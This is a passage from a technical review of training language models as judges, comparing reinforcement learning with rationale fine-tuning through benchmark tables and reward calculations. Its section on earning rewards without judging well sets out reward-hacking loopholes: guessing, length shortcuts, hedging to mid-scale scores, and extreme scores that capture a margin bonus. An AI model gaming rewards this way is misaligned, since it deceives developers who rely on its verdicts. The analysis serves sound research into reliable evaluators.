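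The fine-tuned judge also had a handicap: it gave its scores before its explanation, so the explanation could not affect them. In one PandaLM item, a user asks for study notes on the history of the USA. One answer is vague and repetitive, while the other lists dated events, and all three human annotators preferred the list. JudgeLRM's output identified the wrong founding year in the vague answer and gave that answer a 2 and the list a 9. The fine-tuned judge began with "5,5" and then explained that both answers were relevant and accurate.

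The comparison changed both the training algorithm and whether the judge reasoned before scoring. The study did not include a judge fine-tuned to reason before scoring, which would have separated the effects of the two changes.

### Does fine-tuning help less where reasoning is needed?

Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning struggles with comparisons that demand reasoning. They divided the PandaLM test set into five domains according to the application behind each request, and had a model rate from 1 to 10 how much reasoning each comparison needed. A rating of 5 or more counted as needing reasoning. The gains below are in F1 for the 7B judges:

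| Domain | Needs reasoning | Gain from fine-tuning | Further gain with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office productivity | 6.7% | +15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | +8.4 | +1.7 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | +14.1 | +2.3 |
| Everyday life | 24.2% | +3.6 | +4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | +5.6 | +4.5 |

The claim about fine-tuning is based on the third column. The trend is downward, and a straight line accounts for about half of the variation (R² = 0.53). With only five points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in six, so this is poor evidence for the claim, though the claim may be true.

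The last column is better evidence for reinforcement learning. Its lead over fine-tuning grows steadily with the share of comparisons that need reasoning (R² = 0.95), and a fit this close would rarely occur by chance, even with only five points. But only one of the two judges reasoned before scoring, so the pattern could be due to written reasoning as easily as to reinforcement learning.

The ratings are also questionable. In one example, two answers give different solutions to the equation x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The model rated the comparison 3, meaning that it needed no reasoning, and explained that x = 2 was correct. Both answers were wrong, and the human annotators had called the pair a tie. A little reasoning would have caught the model's mistake, because substituting 2 into the equation gives −20, not 0.

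Even in the entertainment domain, more than 70% of comparisons fell below the threshold for reasoning. Every comparison had its own rating, so a more direct test would have pooled them all, then compared the two judges once on those that needed reasoning and once on those that didn't.

### J1 and EvalPlanner: the same pairs, two ways of learning

Two projects at Meta come closer to isolating the effect of the algorithm, because they used the same training pairs and the same starting models. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a judge called EvalPlanner. Whitehouse and colleagues followed with J1 in May.

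The 22,000 pairs needed no human preference labels. About 17,000 use real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the losing response in each pair answers a distorted version of the request. The other 5,000 use problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, where the winning solution reaches the known answer and the losing one doesn't. The winner is therefore certain for the maths pairs and very likely for the chat pairs.

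EvalPlanner writes a plan for judging the answers to a request before seeing them, then carries out the plan and gives a verdict. To train it, Saha and colleagues had the model write five plans for each request and eight executions of each plan, four for each order of the answers. They sorted the resulting judgements by whether the verdict was right, fine-tuned the model on some of the correct ones, then ran two rounds of DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones.

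J1 also learns from its own judgements, but it uses GRPO and writes new ones throughout training. EvalPlanner learns from stored judgements that it refreshes only once, between the two rounds of DPO. Swamy and colleagues studied a similar contrast. The table shows accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter versions. It includes a distilled model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

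| Benchmark | Untrained | Distilled from R1 | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 65.9% | 66.1% | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 65.7% | 71.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| RewardBench | 85.4% | 86.9% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 69.5% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench | 48.6% | 46.0% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2% | 54.6% | 65.4% | 69.3% |

On the last two benchmarks, a pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. FollowBenchEval, which Saha and colleagues built, has 205 pairs in which one answer obeys every constraint in the request and the other breaks at least one.

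J1 beat EvalPlanner on five of the six benchmarks, two of them by less than one point. EvalPlanner won on RewardBench, also by less than one point. J1's larger leads came on small test sets. Its 3.4-point lead on JudgeBench amounts to 12 pairs, and its 3.9-point lead on FollowBenchEval amounts to eight.

The smaller, 8-billion-parameter judges differed more. J1 led on all six benchmarks, by 2.7 to 11.8 points, while EvalPlanner fell below the untrained model on three of them. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of J1 with an EvalPlanner-style prompt, which asks for a plan and then its execution. It still beat the small EvalPlanner on every benchmark, so the format of the reasoning doesn't explain the gap. Online learning seems to have helped, at least for a weaker starting model.

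The first row of the table is the most relevant to judging quality that has no checkable answer. Reinforcement learning raised the large judge's accuracy there by only 0.4 points, or about 40 of the 10,200 pairs, compared with 7.2 points on tasks with checkable answers. The small judge improved by similar amounts on both, 3.9 and 4.5 points, but it started much lower and ended at 60.3% on human preferences, still below the large model before training.

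Whitehouse and colleagues describe J1 as better than DeepSeek-R1 on tasks that can't be verified, based on the chat and safety categories of RewardBench. On the human preferences in PPE, however, R1 scored 68.0% to J1's 66.3%. A 27-billion-parameter reward model that gives a score without reasoning reached 68.3%, although it was trained on ten times as many pairs.

The distilled model is a poor proxy for a judge fine-tuned on rationales, because its 800,000 training traces taught general reasoning rather than judging. It did worse than the untrained model on JudgeBench. J1's 14-point lead over it on that benchmark shows that training on judging tasks improves a judge.

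A smaller experiment by Saha and colleagues did test fine-tuning on reasons that come before the verdict. They trained a 70B model on 2,500 maths problems and measured its accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0% |
| Verdicts only | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuning on plans, reasoning and verdicts | 86.8% |
| The same fine-tuning, then DPO | 90.5% |

In *EvalPlanner*, adding rationales to verdict-only fine-tuning improved the score by 0.6 points, whereas DPO added 3.7. Rationales helped fine-tuning more clearly in *SageLM*. Their source may explain the difference. A stronger model wrote *SageLM*'s rationales, but *EvalPlanner*'s came from the model being trained, so fine-tuning mainly repeated what that model could already write. DPO also showed the model which of its judgements had failed.

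### Image judges: a direct win

Reinforcement learning has beaten rationale fine-tuning most clearly in training judges of answers about images. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with 40,000 pairs of answers. Each pair had a preference label, from a person or a GPT model, and a long GPT-written rationale organised around five criteria.

For reinforcement learning they discarded the rationales and kept only the labels. They argued that GPT's reasons would turn the judge into a passive imitator, whereas without them it would have to work out for itself how to compare the answers. The match with the label made up 90% of the reward and the format the other 10%. For the comparison, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-VL, on the rationales for the same 40,000 pairs. They tested both on VLRewardBench and MM-RLHF, two benchmarks for image judges:

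| Training | VLRewardBench | MM-RLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 71.8 | 61.3 |
| Rationale fine-tuning, 40,000 pairs | 51.9 | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on format only | 55.6 | 69.6 | 62.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on labels and format | 61.5 | 74.7 | 68.1 |

Reinforcement learning gained 6.8 points on average while using less information than rationale fine-tuning, which gained 0.7. Adding 73,000 examples in which GPT scored and explained single answers barely helped the fine-tuned judge, whose average stayed between 61.9 and 62.5 in three versions. Fine-tuning also made the model worse at answering ordinary questions about images, while reinforcement learning made it better.

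In the experiment in the table's third row, the researchers rewarded the model only for reasoning before it answered, and ignored whether its verdict was right. This produced less than a fifth of the full gain, so rewarding reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement, most of which came from the labels.

The test may still have favoured reinforcement learning. The researchers used the same prompt for their evaluations, asking for reasoning and then a marked final answer, which is the format used in the reinforcement learning training. The fine-tuned judge had learned to write in GPT's five-criterion format. Switching to an unfamiliar format could have lowered its accuracy, though probably not by six points, since the untrained model scored slightly higher with this prompt than without it.

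The type of question matters too. Wang and colleagues note that their training pairs require the judge to decide which answer fits the image and to spot invented details. Checking the image settles many of these questions. As with the altered recordings in *UniSRM*, reinforcement learning did well where the worse answer often had a definite fault. The experiment doesn't show how reinforcement learning would compare with rationale fine-tuning on matters of taste, such as which of two accurate captions reads better.

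### Essays, reviews and medical answers

Meng and Mao (2025), in *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators*, report that reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning by even more on more subjective tasks. Their judge marks student essays, rates how relevant one scientific paper is to another, predicts the star ratings of product reviews and scores summaries. They first used a larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to search for scoring rules that reproduced the human scores. For essays, the rules covered aspects such as organisation, word choice and supporting evidence. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to apply the rules, rewarding it for accurate scores and for ranking pairs of texts correctly.

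| Task and measure | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, agreement with human marks (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.286 | 0.017 | 0.379 |
| Scientific papers, ranking quality (1 = perfect) | 0.821 | 0.874 | 0.934 |
| Reviews, average error in stars | 1.21 | 1.93 | 0.366 |
| Summaries, correlation with human scores | 0.401 | 0.168 | 0.466 |

The fine-tuned judge did worse than the untrained model on three of the four tasks. On essays, it agreed with the human marks barely more than chance, and on a five-star scale, its average error was nearly two stars. These results suggest a fault in this fine-tuned baseline more than a limit of fine-tuning. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019 used as a task-specific baseline, had an average error of only 0.226 stars and beat even the judge trained with reinforcement learning.

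In a separate test, Meng and Mao fine-tuned the model on written reasoning that had led to accurate scores during the search for rules. This variant lost more accuracy than any other they tried. They suggest this happened because the successful examples were mostly texts that were easy to score, and because the reasoning sometimes misjudged individual aspects even when the final score was right. Both problems could affect any developer who selects rationales by checking the final score. Meng and Mao also expect their own method to work poorly when assessors don't share a common standard, as is often the case for creative work.

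A result from August 2026 goes against reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) trained biomedical judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model the small J1 was trained from, and copied J1's reward and several of its settings. They made the training pairs by altering correct material, for example by deleting details extracted from a clinical trial report or changing the numbers in a medical calculation. A program could determine which answer was better, so the labels were about as reliable as possible.

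In a study by De Oliveira and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone made the judge 0.06 less accurate than the untrained model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best judge, with an accuracy of 0.81, was first trained on judgements by Claude Opus 4.6 that reached the right verdict. The researchers conclude that the judge needed some knowledge of the field before reinforcement learning could help.

Their result shows that reliable labels aren't enough. A judge that doesn't understand the medicine will still guess right about half the time, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning that came before the lucky guess. This may explain the result, but the training differed from J1's in other ways. The researchers used LoRA instead of updating the whole model, and tested only one model because their runs with Qwen often produced unusable output.

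### What the fine-tuned models learned from

The value of each comparison depends on what the fine-tuned model had to imitate. The table also includes the speech judge *WavReward*.

| Comparison | What the fine-tuned model learned from | Does it test rationale fine-tuning against reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| *WavReward* | Scores without reasons | No |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4's scores, followed by explanations | Only with reasons after the verdict |
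| Whitehouse and colleagues, against EvalPlanner | Its own reasoning before the verdict, then DPO | In part, because DPO did much of the training |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, against the distilled model | General reasoning traces | No |
| Wang and colleagues, on images | GPT's rationales for the same pairs | Yes |
| Meng and Mao, main comparison | The same training data, in an unstated format | Unclear |
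| Meng and Mao, separate test | Reasoning that led to accurate scores | Yes, but with signs of faulty fine-tuning |
| De Oliveira and colleagues | Claude's judgements, with reasoning before the verdict | Yes |

Only the image study tests rationale fine-tuning directly and shows a convincing win for reinforcement learning. The biomedical study also tests it directly, but reinforcement learning alone made results worse there. The evidence that reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning on labels alone, or on verdicts followed by reasons, is broader and covers text and speech.

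The image study and *SageLM* still disagree, even though both fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on rationales derived from a GPT model. Their different tests may explain why. *SageLM*'s test labels may have favoured a judge that had learned to imitate GPT-4, whereas the image judges faced separate benchmarks, where imitating GPT would help less. JudgeLRM's results fit this explanation, because the fine-tuned 7B judge nearly matched JudgeLRM on GPT-4's labels but fell well behind it on human labels. If this explanation is right, tests labelled by the teacher model make fine-tuning look better than it would to human users.

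## How can a judge earn a rule-based reward without judging well?

A judge can match the reference label without good reasons. The simplest way is to guess, which is right about half the time when there are two answers. A judge can also follow a shortcut that happens to predict the labels, or exploit the partial credit in a more elaborate reward. Some of these weaknesses follow from how the reward is calculated, and others have turned up in trained judges.

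### Guessing between two answers

Suppose that a share s of the judge's rollouts reason soundly and reach the right verdict with probability a. The other rollouts have flawed reasons and are right with probability g. An outcome-only reward goes to every right verdict, so the share of rewarded rollouts with flawed reasons is

F = (1 − s)g / (sa + (1 − s)g)

Suppose half of the rollouts have sound reasoning and reach the right verdict 95% of the time, while the other half have flawed reasoning and are right 55% of the time, slightly above chance. Sound rollouts with a right verdict make up 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of the total, and flawed rollouts with a right verdict make up 0.5 × 0.55 = 27.5%. F, the share of rewarded rollouts with flawed reasoning, is therefore 27.5 / 75, or about 37%.

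If the task were a maths problem with a thousand possible answers instead of a choice between two, a random guess would be right once in a thousand times, and F would fall to 0.1%. Even if flawed working reached the right answer 5% of the time, F would be only 5%.

Wang and colleagues use this contrast to argue that outcome-only rewards suit mathematics much better than judging. Developers who train models on maths already treat a small set of possible answers as a problem, they note, and either drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model must fill in the answer. A pairwise judge has to choose between two answers, so its developers can't do the same. (The 37% is only an illustration, but Wang and colleagues measured rates of 26% to 44% in three existing models, which a later section discusses.)

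Rewarding a flawed rollout does not by itself ruin the training, because GRPO also penalises wrong verdicts, and flawed reasons lead to more of those. What matters is the average advantage of each kind of rollout. If p is the overall share of right verdicts, sound rollouts have an average advantage of (a − p) / √(p(1 − p)) in a large group, and flawed ones have the same with g in place of a. When half of the rollouts are sound, the two averages are equal and opposite:

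| Task | Sound reasons, right | Flawed reasons, right | Rewarded rollouts with flawed reasons | Average advantage, sound and flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 95% | 55% | 37% | +0.46 and −0.46 |
| Two answers, disputed labels | 80% | 55% | 41% | +0.27 and −0.27 |
| A thousand answers, random guesses | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% | +0.95 and −0.95 |
| A thousand answers, lucky working | 95% | 5% | 5% | +0.90 and −0.90 |

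Training still favours sound reasons in every row, but the incentive is half as strong for a pairwise judge as for a maths model. The incentive is weaker still when people disagree about the labels, because even a careful judge then fails to match some of them. The second row assumes that a careful judge matches 80% of the labels, in line with how often Zheng and colleagues found that people agree with each other.

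Shortcuts are a worse problem than random guesses. Suppose careful reading matches the label on 65% of difficult pairs, while choosing the longer answer matches it on 70%. The shortcut then has the higher average advantage, and more training data of the same kind will strengthen the judge's reliance on it.

### Swapping the answers exposes some guesses

If a judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places, the content of the answers can't have determined it. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used this test to look for guessing in 11 judges. The judges were fairly consistent on three benchmarks covering helpfulness, long-form answers and summaries, but much less so on the harder pairs in JudgeBench. Judges trained with reinforcement learning had the same problem. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO, picked the same answer in both orders only 66% of the time on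 ReasoningJudgeBench, the paper's own set of 1,483 difficult pairs.

Counting the verdicts that flip when the answers are swapped understates how often a judge guesses. A judge that chooses at random each time will still agree with itself on half of the pairs, so there may be one undetected guess for every detected one. The swap also doesn't reveal shortcuts such as preferring the longer answer, since the same answer is longer in either order. High consistency on chat and summaries is therefore weak evidence that a judge has assessed them well.

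Plain reinforcement learning reduces flips somewhat, probably because a better judge has less need to guess. On comparisons from the JudgeLM dataset, Chen and colleagues found that JudgeLRM gave consistent verdicts 84.5% of the time, up from 77.1% for the untrained model. But the remaining bias changed direction. The untrained model favoured the first answer in 13.0% of cases and the second in 9.9%, while JudgeLRM favoured the first in 5.4% and the second in 10.1%.

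### A lucky verdict reinforces the whole rationale

GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, and the standard formula averages over the rollout's length. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the rationales of their pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens during training. At that length, a one-token final verdict contributes about 0.2% of the rollout's update even though it decides the reward, and the rationale contributes the rest.

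Within a single rollout, GRPO does no *credit assignment*, which is the task of identifying which parts of an output contributed to its success. If a rationale contains four sound observations and one false one, and the verdict is right, training makes all five more likely.

Over many rollouts, a false statement that tends to produce wrong verdicts will have a negative average advantage, so the judge will make it less often. But a false statement that appears equally often before right and wrong verdicts has an average advantage of zero, so training doesn't discourage it. For example, a judge could keep misdating the French Revolution indefinitely if the date didn't affect which answer it chose.

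Explanations contradicted scores in *SageLM* partly because training could correct an explanation only to the extent that it affected the score.

Averaging over length also penalizes each token less in a long failure than in a short one. For a wrong verdict with an advantage of −1.73, the formula penalizes each token by about 0.009 if the rollout has 200 tokens, but only 0.003 if it has 600. J4R's outputs grew by nearly 50% during training, and JudgeLRM's also lengthened. The extra text may have been useful reasoning, but the averaging could also have caused it, so length alone is poor evidence that a judge has learned to reason more carefully.

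### Three reward formulas and their loopholes

The judges in *SageLM*, *JudgeLRM* and *J1* earned their rewards by different rules:

| Judge | Reward for one rollout |
|---|---|
| *SageLM*'s GRPO judge | exp(−(ŝ − s)² / 2σ²) + 0.5 × format |
| JudgeLRM | format + order + closeness + margin, from −2.5 to 4.2 |
| J1 | 1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0 |

In the first formula, ŝ is the judge's score from 1 to 5, s is the reference score, and σ sets the width of the bell curve. The format term is 1 if the judge puts its reasoning and answer inside the required tags, and 0 otherwise. The previous section listed the values of JudgeLRM's four parts.

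The loopholes described here are deduced from these formulas. They show which behaviour each reward favours, but a judge might not discover that behaviour in training.

**SageLM.** A bell curve gives partial credit for near misses, so an unsure judge does best by staying near the middle of the scale. The paper gives no value for σ. If it is 1, a score that is one point off earns 0.61, and a score that is two points off earns 0.14. Suppose the judge has no idea how good an answer is, so that all five reference scores are equally likely:

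| Judge's score | Average reward if σ = 1 | Average reward if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With the wider curve, a judge that always wrote 3 would earn 0.50 for accuracy and 0.50 for its tags, or two-thirds of the maximum reward of 1.5. The narrower curve almost removes the advantage of hedging, so the size of this loophole depends on the missing value.

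A middling score is a reasonable estimate when a judge is unsure, but it does harm when developers use the scores to compare answers. Suppose two answers have reference scores of 4 and 3. A judge that scores them 5 and 4 picks the right winner and earns 0.61 for each, or 1.21 in total before the format reward. Scores of 4 and 4 wrongly call a tie but earn 1.61. Scores of 3 and 4 pick the wrong winner and earn 1.21, the same as 5 and 4. These three cases rank the same for any σ, because the formula ignores which answer comes out ahead. This fits the result that GRPO beat label-only fine-tuning on exact scores but not on comparisons.

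JudgeLRM's order reward (+2 or −1.5) closes that loophole, but its margin bonus of 0.2, which Chen and colleagues intended as a reward for confidence, opens another. Suppose the reference scores are 8 and 4. Scores of 8 and 5 are one point off in total and earn 3.6. Scores of 9 and 3 are two points off but earn 3.8, because the gap is wide enough for the bonus. A judge that can pick the better answer but can't get close to the exact scores should write 10 and 1, which secures the bonus every time.

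The formula also pushes JudgeLRM to pick a winner when it is unsure, whereas *SageLM*'s formula pushes an unsure judge towards the middle. If 10% of comparisons are ties, as in the PandaLM test set, a judge that picks a winner at random is right 45% of the time, and its average order reward is 0.45 × 2 − 0.55 × 1.5, or about 0.08. A judge that always calls a tie averages −1.15.

J1's rule has only two reward values, so a judge can't exploit partial credit. It can still earn the reward by guessing correctly or by using a shortcut in the training data. In most of the training pairs, the losing answer responds to a distorted version of the user's request. A judge could get many of these pairs right by checking which answer fits the request, without assessing the quality of either answer. This shortcut would help little when both answers fit, as they often do in real preference data. The large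 J1 gained only 0.4 points on human preferences, which is consistent with it having learned the shortcut but doesn't prove it.

GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so a bonus of 0.2 can have as much effect as an order reward of 2. For example, eight JudgeLRM rollouts might all have the right format and the right order, with none close enough for the closeness reward. If four have a wide enough gap for the bonus, they earn 3.2 and the other four earn 3.0. Their advantages are then +1 and −1, the same as if four verdicts had been right and four wrong.

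Advantage normalization amplifies format rewards in the same way. If all eight verdicts are right but one rollout lacks a tag, the seven correctly formatted rollouts each get an advantage of +0.38 and the other gets −2.65. These values are the same whether the format reward is worth 1 point or 0.1. Without a format reward, the group would have provided no training signal. The judge can earn the format reward with any text inside the tags.

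### What has gone wrong in training

Chen and colleagues tested a length bonus by giving JudgeLRM an extra 0.2 when its reasoning exceeded 120 tokens and deducting 1 when it hit the maximum length. Rewarding longer reasoning didn't improve the judge. Its F1 score on PandaLM fell from 75.05 to 71.34, while its overall agreement with the human labels stayed at 78.28%. It probably got worse at the less common verdicts, which count for more in an F1 score averaged over win, lose and tie than in overall agreement. The researchers didn't test the margin bonus separately, since they removed it only together with the closeness reward.

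Wang and colleagues found signs that an outcome-only reward encourages stock phrases. They trained two judges with the same settings, except that one also earned a reward for the content of its reasons (covered in a later section). On the same validation set, the outcome-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while the other used 4,436. The outcome-only judge relied more on words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", while the other more often called an answer "incorrect" or "unusable". General praise fits almost any answer, so it seldom affects the verdict, and credit assignment would predict that training leaves it in place. However, a repetitive judge can still be right, so a small vocabulary doesn't prove poor judging.

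Rewarding the rationale also causes problems. In long training runs, Wang and colleagues saw judges repeat the same critique, which raised the reward for their rationales while their verdicts got worse.

The evidence for hedging is thinner. *SageLM* gives accuracy and agreement for its GRPO judge, which don't reveal whether its scores bunched around 3.

### Do format rewards and penalties help?

Whitehouse and colleagues tried two additions to J1's reward with the 8-billion-parameter judge. Adding a format reward changed the judge's scores on six benchmarks by −1.7 to +1.0 points. Adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts changed them by −6.3 to +2.9 points. They concluded that the simplest reward worked best and that both additions made the judge slightly worse.

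The penalty should have made almost no difference. Replacing a reward of 0 with −1 lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation, and standardisation cancels both changes. In a group with six right verdicts out of eight, the advantages are +0.58 for right verdicts and −1.73 for wrong ones under either rule. Only a third reward level, for example for outputs with no readable verdict, would change them. The differences that Whitehouse and colleagues saw are therefore probably chance variation between training runs. The 6.3-point drop was on a benchmark of 205 pairs, so it amounts to 13 pairs.

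This gives a rough measure of how much J1's scores vary by chance, and every change from the format reward is within that range. Format rewards didn't help J1, but the changes are too small to show that they hurt it. They may be more useful for a starting model that often fails to produce a readable verdict.

### Rewarding a judge for being right in both orders

J1 counters guessing mainly with a consistency reward. The training batch contains each pair in both orders, and the judge earns 1 only if it picks the better answer both times. A judge that always picks the first answer is rewarded half the time under the plain rule but never under this one. A judge that guesses at random earns the consistency reward only a quarter of the time.

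Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that the judge reasons soundly on half of the questions and poorly on the other half, whichever order it sees the answers in. Sound reasoning is right in both orders 0.95² = 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning 0.55² = 30% of the time. Rewarding the judge only when it is right in both orders therefore cuts the share of rewards that go to flawed reasoning from 37% to 25%. Shortcuts such as preferring the longer answer still earn as much as before, because they pick the same answer in either order.

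The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter judges on the PPE pairs with checkable answers. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict flips (or ties) | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, pairwise | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| J1, each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| J1, each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
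| J1, both orders with consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |
| J1, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% |

Showing the judge both orders made no difference to how often its verdict flipped on this benchmark. Flips fell only when the reward depended on consistency, from 36.8% to 28.7% of pairs. Only 4.8 points of that 8.1-point drop came from pairs that the judge now got right in both orders, and the other 3.3 came from pairs that it now got wrong in both.

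When Whitehouse and colleagues showed each pair in a single order, the judge was right 59.2% of the time without the consistency reward and 58.4% with it. The reward made the judge's verdicts more consistent without making it better at telling good answers from bad ones. Some of that consistency also makes errors harder to detect. Developers who run both orders can spot a flipped verdict and treat the pair as a tie, but this check doesn't catch a judge that is wrong both times.

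The other fix is the pointwise version of J1, which scores each answer from 0 to 10. Whitehouse and colleagues had no reference scores for single answers, so they trained it on the same pairs and rewarded it when it gave the better answer the higher score. This judge was right on 53.8% of pairs, almost ten percentage points more than the best pairwise version got right in both orders.

Much of that lead comes from how accuracy is measured. A pairwise judge has to pick the better answer in both orders to be counted right, while a pointwise judge only has to give the better answer a higher score. If a coin toss settled its ties, the pointwise judge would be right 58.5% of the time, about the same as the pairwise judge in a single order. The larger judges are similarly close, at 71.9% for the pointwise version and 72.9% for the pairwise one. Pointwise training is a good way to remove position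 bias, but it doesn't solve the guessing problem, because the reward still depends on a single choice between two answers. A judge that gave random scores from 0 to 10 would score the better answer higher 45% of the time.

### How J4R changes GRPO

Xu and colleagues left the reward alone and changed the calculation of the advantage instead. Plain GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated prompts, even if both are in the training data. Their method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO, compares them directly:

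1. **Sample both orders.** The judge writes 32 rollouts for each pair, 16 with the better answer first and 16 with it second.
2. **Score each rollout.** A right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with 0.5 added for correct formatting or deducted for bad formatting.
3. **Compute two advantages.** The first compares the rollout with the 16 that saw the same order. The second compares it with all 32.
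4. **Add them together.** The sum is the weight for every token in the rollout.

Suppose that a judge favours whichever answer it sees first. It gets 14 of 16 verdicts right when the better answer comes first, but only 6 of 16 when it comes second. Leaving out the format reward, the advantages are:

| Position of the better answer | Verdict | Within its order | Across both orders | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
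| First | Right | +0.38 | +0.77 | +1.15 |
| First | Wrong | −2.65 | −1.29 | −3.94 |
| Second | Right | +1.29 | +0.77 | +2.07 |
| Second | Wrong | −0.77 | −1.29 | −2.07 |

In the ten rollouts in the last row, the judge chose wrongly because of position bias. Plain GRPO would give them a mild penalty of −0.77, because mistakes are common in that order. Comparing them with all 32 rollouts increases the penalty to −2.07, because the judge can usually get this pair right.

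The comparison within each order also matters. The comparison across both orders gives every right verdict the same advantage, +0.77, although right verdicts are much rarer when the better answer comes second. Adding the within-order advantage gives those rare right verdicts the largest positive weight. When Xu and colleagues used only the comparison across orders, the judge barely improved.

They trained all the versions from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs of answers to maths and logic problems. A verdict counts as right only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders, and as consistent if it picks the same answer in both:

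| Training | JudgeBench, right | JudgeBench, consistent | ReasoningJudgeBench, right | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| Rationale fine-tuning | 42.9% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 57.1% |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| GRPO, both orders, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
| Comparison across orders only | 49.1% | 69.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% |
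| J4R | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

J4R beat plain GRPO by 4.9 points on JudgeBench, or 17 of the 350 pairs, and by 3.7 points on ReasoningJudgeBench, or 55 of the 1,483. On JudgeBench, it was also wrong in both orders slightly less often than GRPO trained on both orders (24.3% of pairs instead of 26.0%). Unlike J1's consistency reward, the method seems to have made the judge's choices more accurate as well as more consistent. However, it needs large groups of rollouts. With 16 rollouts per pair instead of 32, J4R scored 40.9% on ReasoningJudgeBench, slightly below plain GRPO with 32.

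In another direct test in the table, fine-tuning on rationales made the judge worse. The teacher that wrote the rationales, Llama-3.1-70B, scored only 38.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench, barely more than the 7-billion-parameter judge scored before training. When all 20 of the teacher's judgements on a pair agreed, Xu and colleagues trained on the label without a rationale, so the judge also had to learn from two formats. The result is stronger evidence against copying a weak teacher than against fine-tuning itself.

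J4R was trained only on pairs with checkable answers, which made it a worse judge on some other tasks. Its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a benchmark of helpfulness and safety and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long-form answers, though it rose from 64.2% to 66.9% on summaries. When Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model that was initially a much weaker judge, the same training improved all three scores by 4 to 12 points.

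## What does a judge learn from written rationales, and where does this fail?

*SageLM*'s judge improved when its training data included reasons as well as labels. In other studies, rationales helped some judges, made no difference to others, and lowered the accuracy of a judge of short stories by six points. The effect depends largely on who wrote the rationales and how much weight the training loss gives to the verdict.

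### Why a rationale might teach more than a label

The label on a pair of answers carries at most one bit of information, and many rules can fit it. For the French Revolution pair, the label A is consistent with preferring accurate answers, longer answers, answers that list several causes, or whichever answer comes first. Ruling out the bad rules takes many more pairs, and labels alone can never rule out a bad rule that always agrees with them. If a rationale gives B's inaccuracy as the reason for the label, far fewer rules fit.

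A rationale also gives the judge more to learn from in each example, because the loss covers every token. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) measured how well Mistral-7B, an open model, could predict GPT-4's rationales before any fine-tuning. On average, the model was as unsure of each token as if choosing among about eight equally likely ones, or about three bits per token. A 150-token rationale therefore holds about 440 bits, compared with one bit for the label. Most of those bits concern wording, such as whether to write "accurate" or "correct", so 440 bits is a loose upper limit on what the rationale can teach about quality.

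Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, tested whether rationales help a judge avoid learning the false rule that longer solutions are better. For maths problems with one right and one wrong solution, they had GPT-4o pad the right solutions in the training data with a rephrased copy of the same text, so that length predicted the label. They trained their judge, Con-J, with and without rationales. On unpadded test pairs in which the preferred solution was shorter, the judge trained with rationales was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the judge trained without them. Rationales made the judge rely less on length, but its accuracy was still not far above chance.

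Without the artificial padding, rationales made no significant difference to Con-J's accuracy on creative text, maths or code. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers already contain the reasoning a judge needs, which is plausible for a worked maths solution but less so for a poem or a headline. Con-J also learned from pairs of good and bad judgements instead of by fine-tuning alone, so the experiment is better evidence about rationales in general than about fine-tuning on them.

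### Does it matter whether the verdict comes first?

If q is the prompt, r the rationale and v the verdict, the two orders correspond to two ways of splitting the same probability:

- Rationale first: p(r | q) × p(v | q, r)
- Verdict first: p(v | q) × p(r | q, v)

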